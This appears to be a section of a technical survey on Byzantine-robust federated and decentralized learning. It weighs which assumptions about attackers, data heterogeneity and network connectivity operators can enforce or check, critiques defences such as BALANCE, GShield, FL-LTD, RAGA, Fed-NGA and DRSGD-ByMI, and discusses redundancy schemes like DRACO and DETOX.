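An operator can check only some of the assumptions. The proofs take several quantities as given, including the number of attackers, the heterogeneity of honest data and the connectivity of the honest part of the network. An operator can make some conditions hold through the design of the model and the network. But only the attackers know how many attackers there are, and most checks of the other conditions require that number.

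### The number of attackers

Many aggregation rules have a setting, f̂, for the number of attackers they should withstand. The true number, f, may be larger or smaller. Suppose four honest participants send 1, 2, 3 and 4, and two attackers each send 100. A trimmed mean with f̂ = 1 discards the 1 and one of the 100s, so it returns 27.25 instead of the honest mean of 2.5. If the attackers each send a million instead, it returns about 250,000. With f̂ = 2, the result is 3.5 in both cases.

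*Trade-off in Estimating the Number of Byzantine Clients in Federated Learning* proves that underestimating the number of attackers can make training fail. For any estimate f̂ below the true number f, some rule withstands f̂ attackers but has no finite κ against f. Training with such a rule diverges on some smooth losses with bounded heterogeneity, whatever the starting model and constant learning rate.

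These results don't apply to the coordinate-wise median, which has no f̂ to set and stays within the honest range as long as fewer than half the participants are Byzantine. But the median is the same as a trimmed mean with the largest possible f̂, so using it amounts to overestimating f.

An overestimate is costly even if nobody attacks. As in the earlier argument for the best possible κ, suppose f̂ participants send 1 and the rest send 0, so that a rule set to withstand f̂ attackers has to return 0. If the f actual attackers are among those who sent 0, the ratio of squared error to honest variance is

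f̂/(n − f − f̂).

With 20 participants and no attackers, no rule can have a κ below 0.25 when f̂ = 4 or below 0.82 when f̂ = 9. If four of the 20 are attackers, these minimums rise to 0.33 and 1.29.

The paper also proves that, under a uniform bound G, there are losses for which the squared gradient cannot settle below this ratio times G² unless the model never moves. The Byzantine participants in this proof follow the protocol, so all the error comes from the rule ignoring an honest minority. For Krum with nearest-neighbour mixing, κ is at most 84 times the ratio, so the formula shows how the error grows with f̂ but leaves its size very uncertain.

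When heterogeneity grows with the gradient, overestimating the number of Byzantine participants can also make the convergence theorem inapplicable, because the theorem requires κB² < 1. If two of 20 participants are Byzantine and B² = 2, setting the estimate f̂ to 6 instead of 2 raises the smallest possible κ from 0.125 to 0.5. κB² is then at least 1, so the condition fails.

The paper tested the trimmed mean with 16 participants on small colour photographs in ten classes. The table gives the accuracy for several settings.

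| f̂ | No attackers, very uneven data | No attackers, nearly even data | Four attackers, very uneven data | Four attackers, nearly even data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 65.6% | 80.2% | 10.0% | 10.0% |
| 3 | 51.9% | 78.3% | 11.5% | 25.7% |
| 4 | 48.5% | 77.9% | 54.6% | 75.8% |
| 7 | 43.4% | 77.9% | 43.7% | 74.0% |

Assuming three attackers when there were four reduced performance by 43 to 50 points. Assuming seven when there were none reduced it by about two points with nearly even data and 22 with very uneven data. The attackers only sent random noise, so the test doesn't show how much harm a more careful attack would do when the assumed number is wrong.

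### A rule that does not need f

An operator who knows how far apart honest gradients should be can choose a clipping threshold without knowing f. *A Huber Loss Minimization Approach to Byzantine Robust Federated Learning* (Zhao, Yu and Wan, 2024) analyses such a rule, which, like centred clipping, minimises a sum of Huber losses.

Their main theorem assumes that all examples come from one distribution, that extreme gradients are rare, and that every participant has about the same number of examples, N. Under these assumptions, an honest participant's gradient typically differs from the true gradient by an amount proportional to √(d/N), where d is the number of parameters. The threshold is proportional to this amount, up to a logarithmic factor, so if each participant has 100 times as many examples, the threshold is about ten times smaller. The operator still has to know the scale of the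 sampling noise, but not f.

For a fixed number of parameters and a small Byzantine fraction δ, the error has nearly the best possible order, which the trimmed mean achieves when f is known. As δ approaches one half, the part of the error bound due to attackers grows by a further factor of 1/√(1 − 2δ), which is about 3.2 when δ is 45%.

If participants have different amounts of data, the rule gives larger data sets more weight and tighter thresholds. The attackers' share of the examples must then be small, as well as their share of the participants. The server therefore needs trustworthy example counts, because otherwise a participant could gain a lot of weight by falsely claiming a million examples.

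Zhao and colleagues also allow honest participants' distributions to differ moderately, provided that their true gradients scatter randomly around a common mean without extreme values. These differences add an error proportional to δ, to the size of the differences and to d, and collecting more examples per participant does not reduce it. When the data differ greatly, an operator can infer little from the number of examples about how far apart honest gradients should be.

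### Heterogeneity

Allouah and colleagues estimated G and B for a digit classifier with ten honest participants. They first trained it without attackers to find the best model, then chose a very distant model by setting every parameter to 10,000. They computed the variance of the honest gradients and the squared length of their mean at each of 101 evenly spaced models on the line between the two.

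They used the largest variance as the uniform bound. For the (G,B) bound, they tried 100 values of B², for each found the smallest G² that satisfied the condition at all 101 models, and kept the pair with the lowest error bound. The uniform bound gave a far larger error bound than the pair.

Choosing a more distant starting model can exaggerate this contrast. In the regression example with gradients θ and 0, the variance is θ²/4, so the uniform bound is 25 million when starting from θ = 10,000 and 250,000 when starting from θ = 1,000. With B = 1, G is zero in both cases.

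The estimates may also be too low, because the 101 points all lie on one line and the differences may be larger elsewhere. The method always produces a finite error bound, even when no pair below the breakdown point fits the data at every θ. The convergence proof needs the condition to hold only at the models that training visits, but the attackers influence which models those are.

An operator cannot repeat this procedure during an attack, because it requires the honest participants' gradients and the server doesn't know which those are. The operator can instead compute the variance of all n received vectors. The honest variance is at most n/(n − f) times this variance, because leaving out the Byzantine vectors cannot increase the sum of squared distances from the overall mean, and the honest vectors' sum is smallest when measured from their own mean.

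This upper limit is valid whatever the attackers send, but they can make it too high to be useful. Suppose the honest values are 1, 2, 3 and 4. If the one false value is 2.5, the total variance is 1 and the limit is 1.25, which equals the honest variance. If the false value is 100, the limit is about 1,900, so similar data look extremely heterogeneous.

If the server discards outliers before measuring, it can underestimate the variance instead. When the honest values are again 0, 0, 0 and 10 and a Byzantine participant sends a false 0, the server discards the 10 and measures a variance of 0 instead of 18.75. Measuring in a trial run avoids neither problem, since Byzantine participants can take part in the trial too.

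For convex models, the operator can limit B without measuring anything. The formula given earlier, B² = 2L_max/μ − 1, depends on how steeply the honest losses curve, which the operator can influence because honest participants follow instructions. In linear regression with squared error, the operator can tell them to scale every input to a length of at most 1 and add a penalty of (λ/2)‖θ‖² to the loss. This guarantees that B² is at most 1 + 2/λ. The breakdown point is therefore at least 1/5 with λ = 1 and at least 1/23 with λ = 0.1. But a strong penalty pulls the parameters towards zero, so the model may fit the data worse. G remains unknown because it depends on how much honest gradients differ at the best model.

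### The network

The links between participants are easier to observe than their data, but checking them can take too much computation. Zhang, Fata and Sundaram (2012), in *Robustness of Complex Networks with Implications for Consensus and Contagion*, proved that testing whether a graph is r-robust is coNP-complete for any r of at least 2. This means that two poorly connected groups are enough to prove that a graph fails, but no known method can always quickly confirm that no such groups exist. Most computer scientists expect that no such method is possible. For r = 1 the test is easy, because a graph is 1-robust exactly when it is connected.

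Checking every pair of groups would take about 1.7 billion comparisons for 20 participants and more than 10⁴⁷ for 100. *Determining r- and (r,s)-Robustness of Digraphs Using Mixed Integer Linear Programming* (2019) instead writes the problem in a form that standard optimisation software can solve. It also gives two less complex formulations that only bound the largest r.

*A Sample-Based Algorithm for Approximately Testing r-Robustness of a Digraph* (2022) uses sampling to distinguish graphs that are not r-robust from graphs that are (r + εn)-robust. With 1,000 participants, r = 3 and ε = 0.05, the test can distinguish a graph that is not 3-robust from one that is 53-robust, but it has no guarantee for graphs that are 3-robust but not 53-robust. Everyone in a 53-robust graph has at least 53 neighbours, so at this precision the test cannot be relied on to confirm that a sparse network is 3-robust.

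Building a robust network is easier than testing one. For example, a complete network of five participants is 3-robust, and it stays 3-robust if every newcomer links to at least three existing members. This is because a newcomer in a group by itself has three neighbours outside the group, and when it joins a larger group, the other members keep all their outside neighbours. A network of 100 participants built this way can have as few as 295 links.

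Random networks with enough links also tend to be r-robust. Zhang and colleagues showed that, as random networks grow, r-robustness appears at the same density of links as a weaker property, which is that removing any r − 1 participants leaves the network connected. For 1,000 participants and r = 3, that density is about 11 links per participant. The result holds for nearly all very large random networks, so it does not guarantee that any particular network is r-robust.

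#### The positions of the attackers

Even a network that is certainly robust may have too many attackers around one honest participant. When a proof allows f attackers in each neighbourhood, the operator may want to know the total number this allows, such as the ten attackers in the earlier network of 40.

Sundaram and Gharesifard proved that finding the size of the largest such group is NP-hard in general, so no fast method is known for this either. The size matters even when every node is honest, because the algorithm has to ignore the group, as in the network of 40. If the group's t members have losses (x − b)² and the other n − t nodes have losses (x − a)², any algorithm that always stays within the range of the honest optima misses the best common value by |b − a| × t/n.

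Where the attackers are also affects whether the network meets the condition on μ₂, the algebraic connectivity of its honest part. Gaucher and colleagues note that the same network can meet their condition when attackers are well spread out but fail it when the attackers choose their own positions.

In one example network, 100 participants are all linked to a core of five, with no other links, and one participant is Byzantine. The clipped sum CS₊ has a guarantee only if μ₂ exceeds 4. The guarantee holds if the Byzantine participant is outside the core, where μ₂ is 5, but fails if it is inside, where μ₂ is 4. A random fault would hit the core only 5% of the time, but an attacker would target it. Pirani and colleagues use a similar contrast to distinguish faults from attacks.

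The operator can allow for the worst positions by using the whole network's μ₂, which a computer can calculate quickly. Suppose no honest participant has Byzantine neighbours with a total weight above b. Then

μ₂ of the honest part ≥ μ₂ of the whole network − b.

This follows from taking the eigenvector for μ₂ of the honest part and giving every Byzantine participant the value zero. The links to Byzantine participants then add at most b to the quantity whose minimum is μ₂ of the whole network. CS₊ therefore has a guarantee whenever μ₂ of the whole network exceeds 5b. This condition is sufficient but not necessary, and checking it still requires an upper limit on b.

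The step size is less of a problem. It must not exceed 1/μ_max for the honest part of the network, and Gaucher and colleagues point out that μ_max for the whole network is at least as large. An operator can therefore use 1/μ_max for the whole network, although smaller steps slow agreement.

### Clipping thresholds

A participant that clips its neighbours' differences at a fixed length τ cannot meet the definition of a robust sum. If all its honest neighbours have the same model as it does, the honest differences are zero, so the definition allows no error. But a Byzantine neighbour can contribute a difference of length τ. If every honest participant has such a neighbour, the attackers can keep moving all the honest models in the same direction, even after those models agree.

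The threshold therefore has to shrink as the honest models approach each other. It must also balance two errors. Clipping an honest difference of length r shortens it by at most r²/(4τ), and the Byzantine neighbours contribute at most bτ. If D is the weighted sum of the squared honest differences, the total error is at most

D/(4τ) + bτ.

This is smallest when τ² = D/(4b). The squared error is then at most bD, which gives the optimal ρ = 1 mentioned earlier. But a participant cannot compute D, because D includes only honest neighbours. The thresholds in He and colleagues' proof for ClippedGossip also depend on the distances to honest neighbours, and Gaucher and colleagues criticise that method for relying on information that participants cannot access.

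Including all neighbours in D does not work. For the earlier differences 1, 2, 2, 3 and a false 100, with b = 1, the ideal threshold is about 2.1. Including the false difference raises the threshold to about 50, so the clipped sum is 58, while the honest differences sum to only 8. CS₊ avoids this problem because it ranks the differences and needs to know only b.

### What an operator can enforce, estimate or only suppose

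The table sorts the main conditions by what an operator can do about them.

| Condition | Status | Method or obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| Limits on curvature, for convex models | Enforce | Scale the inputs and add a penalty |
| An r-robust network | Enforce | Choose the links by a rule that preserves robustness |
| Synchronous rounds | Enforce | Set a deadline and count late participants as Byzantine |
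| Honest variance in the current round | Estimate | Use the variance of all received vectors, which attackers can inflate |
| Connectivity of the honest part | Estimate | Subtract b from μ₂ of the whole network |
| G and B at every model, for neural networks | Suppose | The operator can neither examine every model nor identify the honest gradients |
| Limits on f and b | Suppose | Attackers can behave honestly until they attack |

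Both estimates rely on the assumed limits in the last row. The operator can make those limits more plausible by approving each participant, which prevents one person from registering hundreds of times. But approval does not prevent someone from later breaking into an approved hospital's computer.

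## Do the defences presented as free of assumptions keep that promise?

Most of these defences keep the promise as far as the operator's inputs are concerned. Their theorems, where they have any, still restrict the data, the attackers or both. "No assumption" can mean three things:

- The algorithm takes no such input. For example, nobody has to tell it the number of attackers.
- The theorem has no such condition, so its guarantee holds whatever the data or the network look like.
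- The experiments included such cases, for instance participants with dissimilar data.

A defence can run without an assumption that its guarantee requires. For example, the coordinate-wise median needs no estimate of f, the number of dishonest participants, but it has an error bound only when most participants are honest.

### Accepting only models close to one's own

Fang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Byzantine-Robust Decentralized Federated Learning*, proposed BALANCE, a method for training without a server. In each round, a client trains on its own data and then compares its model xᵢ with each neighbour's model xⱼ. With the paper's settings, it accepts xⱼ if

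‖xⱼ − xᵢ‖ ≤ c × e^(−t/T) × ‖xᵢ‖,

where t is the current round, T is the number of rounds and c = 0.3 sets the tolerance. The client's next model is a weighted average, with weight a on its own model and 1 − a on the mean of the accepted ones.

A client whose one-parameter model is 10 accepts values from 7 to 13 at the start and from about 8.9 to 11.1 at the end. In the first round, the client would therefore count an attacker's value of 12.9 in full and ignore an honest neighbour's value of 14.

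Fang and colleagues write that the defence has "no knowledge about the attacker's strategy nor the communication graph". Clients also don't need to know how many of their neighbours are malicious. All this is true of the algorithm, but the convergence theorem for strongly convex losses has several conditions:

- The common loss Q is smooth with constant L and strongly convex with constant μ.
- On average, every honest client's noisy gradient equals the gradient of Q, and the noise has variance at most σ². Fang and colleagues explain that this means all clients' data come from the same distribution.
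- Honest models never have length above R, and the gradient of Q at these models never has length above M.
- The honest clients stay connected when the malicious ones are removed.
- The learning rate η is at most 1/(4L) and at most 1/μ, and c is at most M/(LR(1 − a)).

After T rounds, the expected value of Q(xᵢ) − Q* for every honest client is then at most

(1 − μη)^T × (initial gap) + 2Lησ²/μ + 2c(1 − a)MR/(μη).

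The first term shrinks as fast as it would without attackers, as Fang and colleagues stress. The last term is a floor that comes from accepting other clients' models. An accepted model is at most cR away from the client's own, so averaging moves the client by at most (1 − a)cR per round, whoever sent the models. Under the conditions above, this raises the loss by at most 2(1 − a)cMR. Dividing that increase by the shrinkage rate μη gives the last term.

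This argument doesn't rely on connections between honest clients or on any limit on the number of attackers, so the bound holds even for a client surrounded by attackers. But the bound is lowest when c is zero, meaning the client accepts only models identical to its own. Since all data come from one distribution, a client training alone already approaches the right minimum. The theorem limits the harm from cooperation but doesn't show any benefit. Even the noise term doesn't shrink as more honest clients join.

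The bound on harm is also loose. With the largest c the theorem allows, the last term is at least 8M²/μ. For any model the client could have, strong convexity and the gradient bound M already guarantee a gap of at most M²/(2μ), which is 16 times smaller.

A second theorem drops the strong convexity assumption and bounds the average squared gradient, again with a floor proportional to c. It still assumes that all data come from one distribution.

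Fang and colleagues point out that their experiments did not need this condition. The main digit test had 20 clients, four of them malicious. Each client had ten neighbours, and about 80% of its data came from a single class. They tried nine attacks across all their tests, including one that used full knowledge of the honest models and the acceptance rule. They judged each method by its worst-performing honest client and report that BALANCE outperformed existing methods. These tests support using BALANCE on dissimilar data, which the theorems do not cover.

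The paper's comparison with other methods also uses "no assumption" in two senses. It describes the clipping method of He and colleagues as needing no knowledge of the share of malicious participants. That is true of the algorithm, but setting the thresholds used in its proof requires knowing that share.

### Filters without a theorem

*GShield* (Sameera K. M., Nicolazzo and colleagues, 2025) describes a server-side filter that works "without prior knowledge of attacker proportions, auxiliary datasets, or assumptions about the data distribution". The filter has no convergence theorem, and it needs a period without attackers.

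During this period, called the safe rounds, the server measures how similar the clients' last-layer gradients are in direction, sorts the clients into two clusters and accepts the larger, denser one. It also records the mean and standard deviation of the similarities in that cluster. In later rounds, it accepts a client only if its similarity score lies within a chosen number of standard deviations of that mean.

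In the experiments, malicious clients joined only after 5, 10 or 15 safe rounds. The image tests lasted 50 rounds, so up to 30% of the training was free of attacks. During the safe rounds, this assumption is much stronger than a limit on f, because it sets f to zero. The filter also always forms two clusters and discards one, so it discards unusual honest clients even in rounds with no malicious clients.

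Sameera K. M. and colleagues tested only label flipping, in which malicious clients change the labels of one class in their data and then train normally. Of the 50 clients, between 5% and 25% were malicious, and the data were uneven. On one set of network-traffic data, with 25% malicious clients and five safe rounds, the model trained with their defence recognised 76.8% of the examples in the attacked class, compared with less than 0.3% for each of four other defences.

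The advantage was much smaller on pictures of clothing, where GShield reached 92.3% and the others between 80.5% and 88.8%. With 15 safe rounds, the best alternative was 0.3 points behind. The paper claims an improvement of about 412% on these pictures with 25% malicious clients, but its results table does not support that figure.

A Byzantine client could evade the filter by sending a normal gradient for the last layer and arbitrary values for the others. If the server averages the accepted updates, those values can move most of the model as far as the attacker likes. So no theorem could bound the harm from Byzantine clients unless the server added another check.

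*Robust Federated Learning for Malicious Clients using Loss Trend Deviation Detection* (Bhaskar, Minimol B and Binu V P, 2026) proposes FL-LTD, which monitors clients' training losses instead of inspecting their updates. Each client reports its loss, and the server calculates how much it has changed since the previous round. The server flags a client if the change is unusually large, or if it is very small while the loss is still high. It then gives the flagged client a lower weight for several rounds.

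The paper says it does not assume identically distributed data, and the algorithm indeed takes no such assumption as an input. But an honest client whose data conflict with everyone else's may have a high loss that hardly changes, and the server would flag that client. A Byzantine client can avoid this by reporting a loss that falls at a normal rate.

Even a flagged client can control the result. Suppose four honest clients each send 1 with weight 1, and a flagged client with weight 0.1 sends −4,140. The weighted mean is then (4 − 414)/4.1 = −100. Blanchard and colleagues' result from the first section applies to every weighted sum with no zero weights, including this one, so FL-LTD cannot have a guarantee against Byzantine clients, whatever the data.

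The experimental evidence comes from one digit-classification test with five clients, one of them malicious, over 20 rounds. FL-LTD reached an accuracy of 0.84, compared with 0.41 for plain averaging. Bhaskar and colleagues describe the attack as a client altering its reported loss. Plain averaging ignores reported losses, so false reports alone cannot explain its low accuracy. The malicious client must also have behaved differently in some way that the paper does not describe. The test included no other robust method, and the paper leaves colluding attackers to future work.

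### When the error vanishes on differing data

Two methods by overlapping teams do have theorems for participants whose data differ. Zuo, Yan and colleagues proposed one of them, RAGA, in *Byzantine-resilient Federated Learning With Adaptivity to Data Heterogeneity* (2024). In each round, every participant takes several training steps on its own and sends the server the average of the gradients it computed. The server takes the geometric median of these averages, weighting each participant by its amount of data.

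Zuo, Yan and colleagues (2024) propose Fed-NGA in *Efficient Federated Learning against Byzantine Attacks and Data Heterogeneity*. The server divides each gradient by its length and takes a weighted average. Each participant can then choose only a direction, so no one can dominate by sending a huge vector. This takes time proportional to dn, as the plain mean does.

Neither method needs to know the number of attackers, but both sets of theorems require attackers to hold less than half of the data. They also require smooth losses and bounded sampling noise. RAGA's theorems, and the first theorem for Fed-NGA, also assume that every honest participant's gradient stays within a fixed distance D of the common gradient at every model. In both papers, the common loss includes the attackers' genuine data, so D restricts those data too.

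Let C be the honest participants' share of the data. With exact gradients and an exact geometric median, RAGA's theorem for non-convex losses limits the average squared gradient in the long run to

16C²D²/(2C − 1)².

This floor reaches zero only if D is zero, meaning that every honest participant has the same gradient as the common loss everywhere. The lower bound on the error floor is then also zero, so the two results agree. When participants' data differ, RAGA, like other robust methods, converges only to within a floor. Sampling noise and an inexact median raise the floor further.

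RAGA's theorem for strongly convex losses has a more basic problem, because no loss can satisfy both of its assumptions. It assumes that honest gradients stay below a fixed length at every possible model, but the gradient of a strongly convex loss grows without limit far from its minimum. The proof would have to confine the models to a bounded region, as Yin and colleagues did.

Fed-NGA's first theorem also leaves a floor. With the best choice of its free constant and exact gradients, the theorem bounds the average gradient length by 8CD/(2C − 1)². The paper gives a floor of D for the case without attackers, but that value leaves out a factor on the other side of the inequality that goes to zero at the same time. The theorem actually gives 8D.

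The table compares the two floors, using the square root of RAGA's. The last column belongs to Fed-NGA's second theorem, explained below.

| Attackers' share of the data | RAGA: floor for gradient length | Fed-NGA, first theorem: floor for gradient length | Fed-NGA, second theorem: honest directions must differ from the common one by less than |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 4D | 8D | 90° |
| 10% | 4.5D | 11.3D | 84° |
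| 20% | 5.3D | 17.8D | 76° |
| 40% | 12D | 120D | 48° |

Even without attackers, both floors are higher than D, the bound for a participant that trains alone. As with BALANCE, the theorems do not show that taking part is better than training alone.

#### Zero error from matching directions

Fed-NGA's second theorem promises zero error "under some mild conditions". It replaces the limit on the distance between gradients with a limit on how much their directions differ. If gradients are exact and each honest direction makes an angle of at most φ with the common gradient, the theorem requires

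C × cos φ > 1 − C.

The left side of the inequality is the least that honest participants contribute toward reducing the loss, and the right side is the most that attackers can contribute against it. If the inequality holds at every model, each short enough step reduces the loss, and the average gradient length goes to zero with a suitably decreasing learning rate.

The condition rules out the cases that produce the error floor. Suppose a model has one parameter, and one honest participant's loss has slope 1 at the minimum of the common loss. Near that minimum, the participant's slope stays close to 1, while the common slope changes from negative to positive. The two slopes have opposite signs where the common slope is negative, so the condition fails there. It can hold around the minimum only if every honest participant's slope is zero at the minimum.

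The theorem's condition requires the honest participants' losses to all have zero gradient at the same model. For convex losses, this means that they share a minimiser. The theorem is consistent with the lower bound, which relies on honest participants with different minima, but its condition is restrictive for participants with really different data.

Normalising gradients can do harm when the condition fails, even without attackers. Suppose that, of ten honest participants, nine send a gradient of −1 and one sends 9. The mean is zero, so the model should stay where it is. Normalisation reduces the 9 to 1 and the mean becomes −0.8, so the model moves.

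Noise causes a similar problem near a minimum, where it outweighs the true gradient and makes the noisy gradient's direction almost random. Zuo and colleagues concede that the conditions on direction are more likely to hold early in training, when gradients are large, and that the first theorem's conditions fit better near convergence. But the first theorem's error bound has a nonzero floor, so it cannot guarantee zero error at the end of training.

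The experiments with both methods used uneven data. Zuo and colleagues tested RAGA with 50 participants, and its accuracy on small colour photographs fell only from 79.3% without attackers to 77.1% when attackers held 40% of the data, but these attackers sent only random noise. The tests of Fed-NGA were harder. When attackers held 30% of the data, its accuracy on the same kind of photographs fell from 54.5% without attacks to between 51% and 52% under each of four attacks, and to 29.2% under a fifth, called "same-value".

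### Exact convergence by removing the attackers

Zhang, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Exact Convergence in Byzantine-Robust Decentralized Learning*, try to avoid the error floor by identifying attackers and cutting them off. They class BALANCE and several other methods as "inexact" because an error remains however long training runs. Their own method, DRSGD-ByMI, has three phases:

1. The participants train for a while with an existing robust method, until the honest models are nearly equal.
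2. Each participant looks for Byzantine neighbours and stops listening to those it finds.
3. The participants continue with ordinary training on the remaining links, with a correction for links that now carry messages in only one direction.

In the second phase, each participant splits a reserved part of its data into two halves, computes a gradient on each and sends both to its neighbours. It then makes a robust estimate of the mean of the first gradients. For each neighbour, it subtracts this estimate from both gradients and takes the inner product of the two differences, suitably scaled.

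If an honest neighbour's deviations are due only to chance, the gradients from its two halves are about as likely to deviate in opposite directions as in the same one, so its score is about as likely to be negative as positive. If a neighbour's data come from a different distribution, both gradients deviate in the same direction, so the score is large and positive.

The participant uses the negative scores to estimate how large the positive scores of honest neighbours are likely to be. Suppose the scores are −4, −2, −1, 1, 2, 3, 40, 50 and 60, and the participant accepts an estimated false-alarm rate of up to 20% among the neighbours it removes. With a threshold between 3 and 4, three scores lie above the threshold and one lies below its negative, so the estimated rate is one third, which is too high. With a threshold just above 4, no score lies below its negative, so the estimate falls to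 zero and the participant removes the three neighbours with scores of 40, 50 and 60.

Zhang and colleagues say that this controls false alarms "without requiring restrictive distributional assumptions". The test does not depend on the shape of the honest distribution, and participants do not need to know how many neighbours are Byzantine. But the method assumes that all honest participants draw their data from the same distribution. An honest hospital with unusual patients would deviate in the same direction on both halves, and a more sensitive test would remove it more reliably.

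Zhang and colleagues also assume that the attackers are detectable. They model each attacker as a machine with data from another distribution, and require its true gradient to differ from the honest one by more than the sampling noise and the error in the estimated mean. This excludes the attackers behind Yin and colleagues' lower bound, who hide within the sampling noise, so exact convergence is possible without contradicting that bound.

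Under the usual definition, a Byzantine participant could compute honest gradients during the second phase and attack in the third. The third phase has no robust aggregation, so a single attacker that escaped detection could do as much harm as with plain averaging.

The remaining network must also connect the honest participants, even though the test removes some honest neighbours by mistake. One result shows that, with high probability, participants with few Byzantine neighbours each lose at most 2(log m)³ honest neighbours when the number of machines, m, is sufficiently large. For m = 1,000, this limit is about 659, so it is of little use for networks of ordinary size.

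If all these conditions hold, the gradient goes to zero at the same rate, up to constants, as in standard training without attackers, even for non-convex losses. This result is stronger than BALANCE's theorem, but it applies to a much narrower class of attackers.

### How researchers test such defences

Without a theorem that covers dissimilar data, the case for a defence depends on its experiments. *Decoding FL Defenses* (Khan, Shejwalkar and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 50 papers on defences for federated learning, in which participants train a shared model without revealing their data. The survey recorded the data used, how they were divided, the type and size of the system, the training algorithm, the attacks and the measure of success.

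They identified six pitfalls in these choices. About 30% of the papers used only MNIST, a set of handwritten digits on which models are hard to damage whichever defence is used. About 40% used simplistic attacks. Another pitfall is using a training algorithm that converges slowly.

Khan and colleagues then retested three defences, usually with 20% malicious clients that knew the aggregation rule and all honest gradients. One of their attacks shifts the mean of the honest updates in a harmful direction chosen for the data, by the largest amount that still gets past the defence. They conclude that the pitfalls had led to wrong conclusions about robustness and a false sense of security.

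The tests of several defences above have similar weaknesses. FL-LTD was tested only on MNIST, with a single malicious client. RAGA was tested only against random noise, and GShield only against clients that changed labels. Khan and colleagues regard such data poisoning as much weaker than an attack that changes the updates directly. Fang and colleagues' tests of BALANCE are more convincing because they include an attack designed with knowledge of the defence.

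### Defences that may work beyond their proofs

A defence may still work where no proof covers it, because a theorem has to hold for the worst data and attacks that its conditions allow. For instance, the random sampling method of El Mrini and colleagues reached high accuracy with far more attackers than its theorem permits.

Evidence for this reply should come from attacks designed to defeat each method. In such tests, an attacker could report ordinary losses to FL-LTD while sending reversed updates, or change only the layers that GShield does not inspect. Against DRSGD-ByMI, it could wait until the detection phase ends. If a defence still worked against attackers who knew its rule and searched for the most harmful message it would accept, its success would be much harder to attribute to a poor choice of attack.

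Researchers should also make participants' data less alike in steps until the defence fails, and report where that happens. They should give separate results for honest participants with unusual data, since average accuracy can hide poor accuracy for a small group. They should include a baseline in which participants train alone, because the theorems for BALANCE, RAGA and Fed-NGA don't establish whether cooperation under attack is worthwhile.

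Good results in such tests would justify using a defence on similar data against similar attackers, but not claiming that it works on all data, because an honest minority can send exactly the same messages as a group of attackers.

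## What can replace an assumption about the data?

The impossibility results assume that participants hold data nobody else can see, that the server has no data of its own and must return a single model, and that attackers may send anything. An operator who can change one of these conditions may be able to do without an assumption about honest participants' data, or without an honest majority, but each change has a drawback.

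### Several participants compute the same gradient

An operator that owns the data can give the same examples to several participants. Suppose A, B and C are asked to compute the gradient of the same batch. The true gradient is 1, but C is Byzantine and sends −1,009. The server receives 1, 1 and −1,009 and takes the majority answer, which is the exact gradient. Two copies would not be enough, because the server could not tell whether 1 or −1,009 was false.

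*DRACO* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2018) proved that exact recovery with f attackers requires at least 2f + 1 participants to compute each gradient, however they encode their messages. To see why, suppose only 2f participants compute a gradient. If half of them send messages that fit the value g and the other half send messages that fit h, the server cannot tell which half is lying, because no other participant's message depends on this gradient.

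Their simplest scheme divides the participants into groups of 2f + 1, gives everyone in a group the same batch and takes a majority vote. Another scheme arranges the gradients in a circle. Each participant computes 2f + 1 consecutive gradients and sends one weighted sum of them. The server then solves linear equations to find the false messages.

With either scheme, the trained model is identical to one trained without attackers, so every convergence theorem for ordinary training still applies. The examples may differ as much as they like. In the earlier impossibility examples, an unusual report could come from a liar or from an honest participant with unusual data. Here, honest participants with the same batch must give the same answer, so any disagreement exposes a false message. (The redundancy of Gupta and Vaidya is a different condition, which concerns the minimisers of different participants'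 losses.)

Chen and colleagues trained a 152-layer image classifier on 45 machines, five of them Byzantine, and measured how long each round took. The table gives the times in seconds.

| Method | Computing gradients | Communication | Encoding and decoding | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain mean | 2 | 28 | 0 | 30 |
| Geometric median | 2 | 40 | 212 | 254 |
| DRACO with majority vote | 21 | 39 | 8 | 68 |

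Each machine spent almost 13 times as long computing gradients as with the plain mean, but each round took only a little over twice as long because communication was already slow. The comparison with the geometric median is less informative, since a faster approximation would probably have narrowed the gap.

More attackers require more redundant computation. If ten of 100 participants are Byzantine, each gradient needs 21 copies, and the whole group gets through less work than five reliable machines would. As f approaches half of n, every participant has to compute almost every gradient.

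The method cannot be used with private data. A hospital, for example, would have to send its records to at least 2f other participants, any of which might be Byzantine. The hospitals cannot each use their own records instead, because their gradients would then differ even if everyone was honest.

#### Fewer copies and a robust rule

*DETOX* (Rajput, Charles and colleagues, 2019) reduces the number of copies by giving up exact recovery. The server randomly divides the participants into small groups, gives everyone in a group the same batch and takes a majority vote in each group. It then applies a robust aggregation rule to the groups' results, a few of which may still be false.

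They tested this with 45 machines, five of them Byzantine, in groups of three. A group can cast a false vote only if at least two of its machines are Byzantine. By direct calculation, the expected number of such groups is about 0.43 out of 15, so the Byzantine share falls from 11% of the machines to about 3% of the votes. Exact recovery would have needed 11 copies instead of three.

The groups must be assigned at random, because if the five attackers could choose their groups, they could control two of the 15 votes, or 13%, which is worse than having no groups. Because the groups stay the same throughout training, the attackers must also not be able to take over machines after learning which group each machine is in.

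In general, the number of copies only has to grow with the logarithm of the number of attackers. With 100,000 participants, 1,000 of them Byzantine, the theorem requires 23 copies, compared with 2,001 for exact recovery. At most 14 of the roughly 4,350 votes are then false, with 99% probability. The proof covers Byzantine fractions up to 1/80, far below the 1/9 in the experiments.

Rajput and colleagues also bound the error of the final gradient, assuming that the gradients of single examples come from one distribution with bounded variance. The server can ensure a common distribution by drawing every batch at random from its own data. The resulting error hardly depends on the number of attackers.

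Rajput and colleagues tested the coordinate-wise median against the "a little is enough" attack. On small colour photographs in ten classes, it reached 43.7% accuracy by itself and 86.2% when applied after the votes. With 100 classes, accuracy rose from 8.6% to 59.5%. But the server still has to own the data, and the researchers left a privacy-preserving version to future work.

### Checking a sample of the work

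Other designs repeat only part of the computation. In *Secure Distributed Training at Scale*, everyone can read the whole data set. At each step the peers draw m validators at random, and each validator recomputes another peer's gradient instead of computing its own. With 100 peers and m = 5, checking takes about 5% of the group's capacity, and each attacker is checked about once every 20 steps. An attacker then has a 36% chance of sending 20 false gradients before it is checked, so the run still needs a robust rule to limit the damage in the meantime.

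*SEDULity* (2025), a blockchain design, applies sampling to a training task with many stages. After each stage, the trainer publishes a hash of the model, a short fingerprint that changes if any parameter changes. Committee members later rerun randomly chosen stages and compare the hashes. A single mismatch is enough to reject the task.

Suppose ten committee members each rerun five of 100 stages. A trainer that falsified ten stages has about a 0.5% chance of escaping detection, while one that falsified a single stage has a 60% chance. Sampling is therefore a good defence against a lazy trainer that skips much of the work, but a weaker one against an attacker who needs only one false update.

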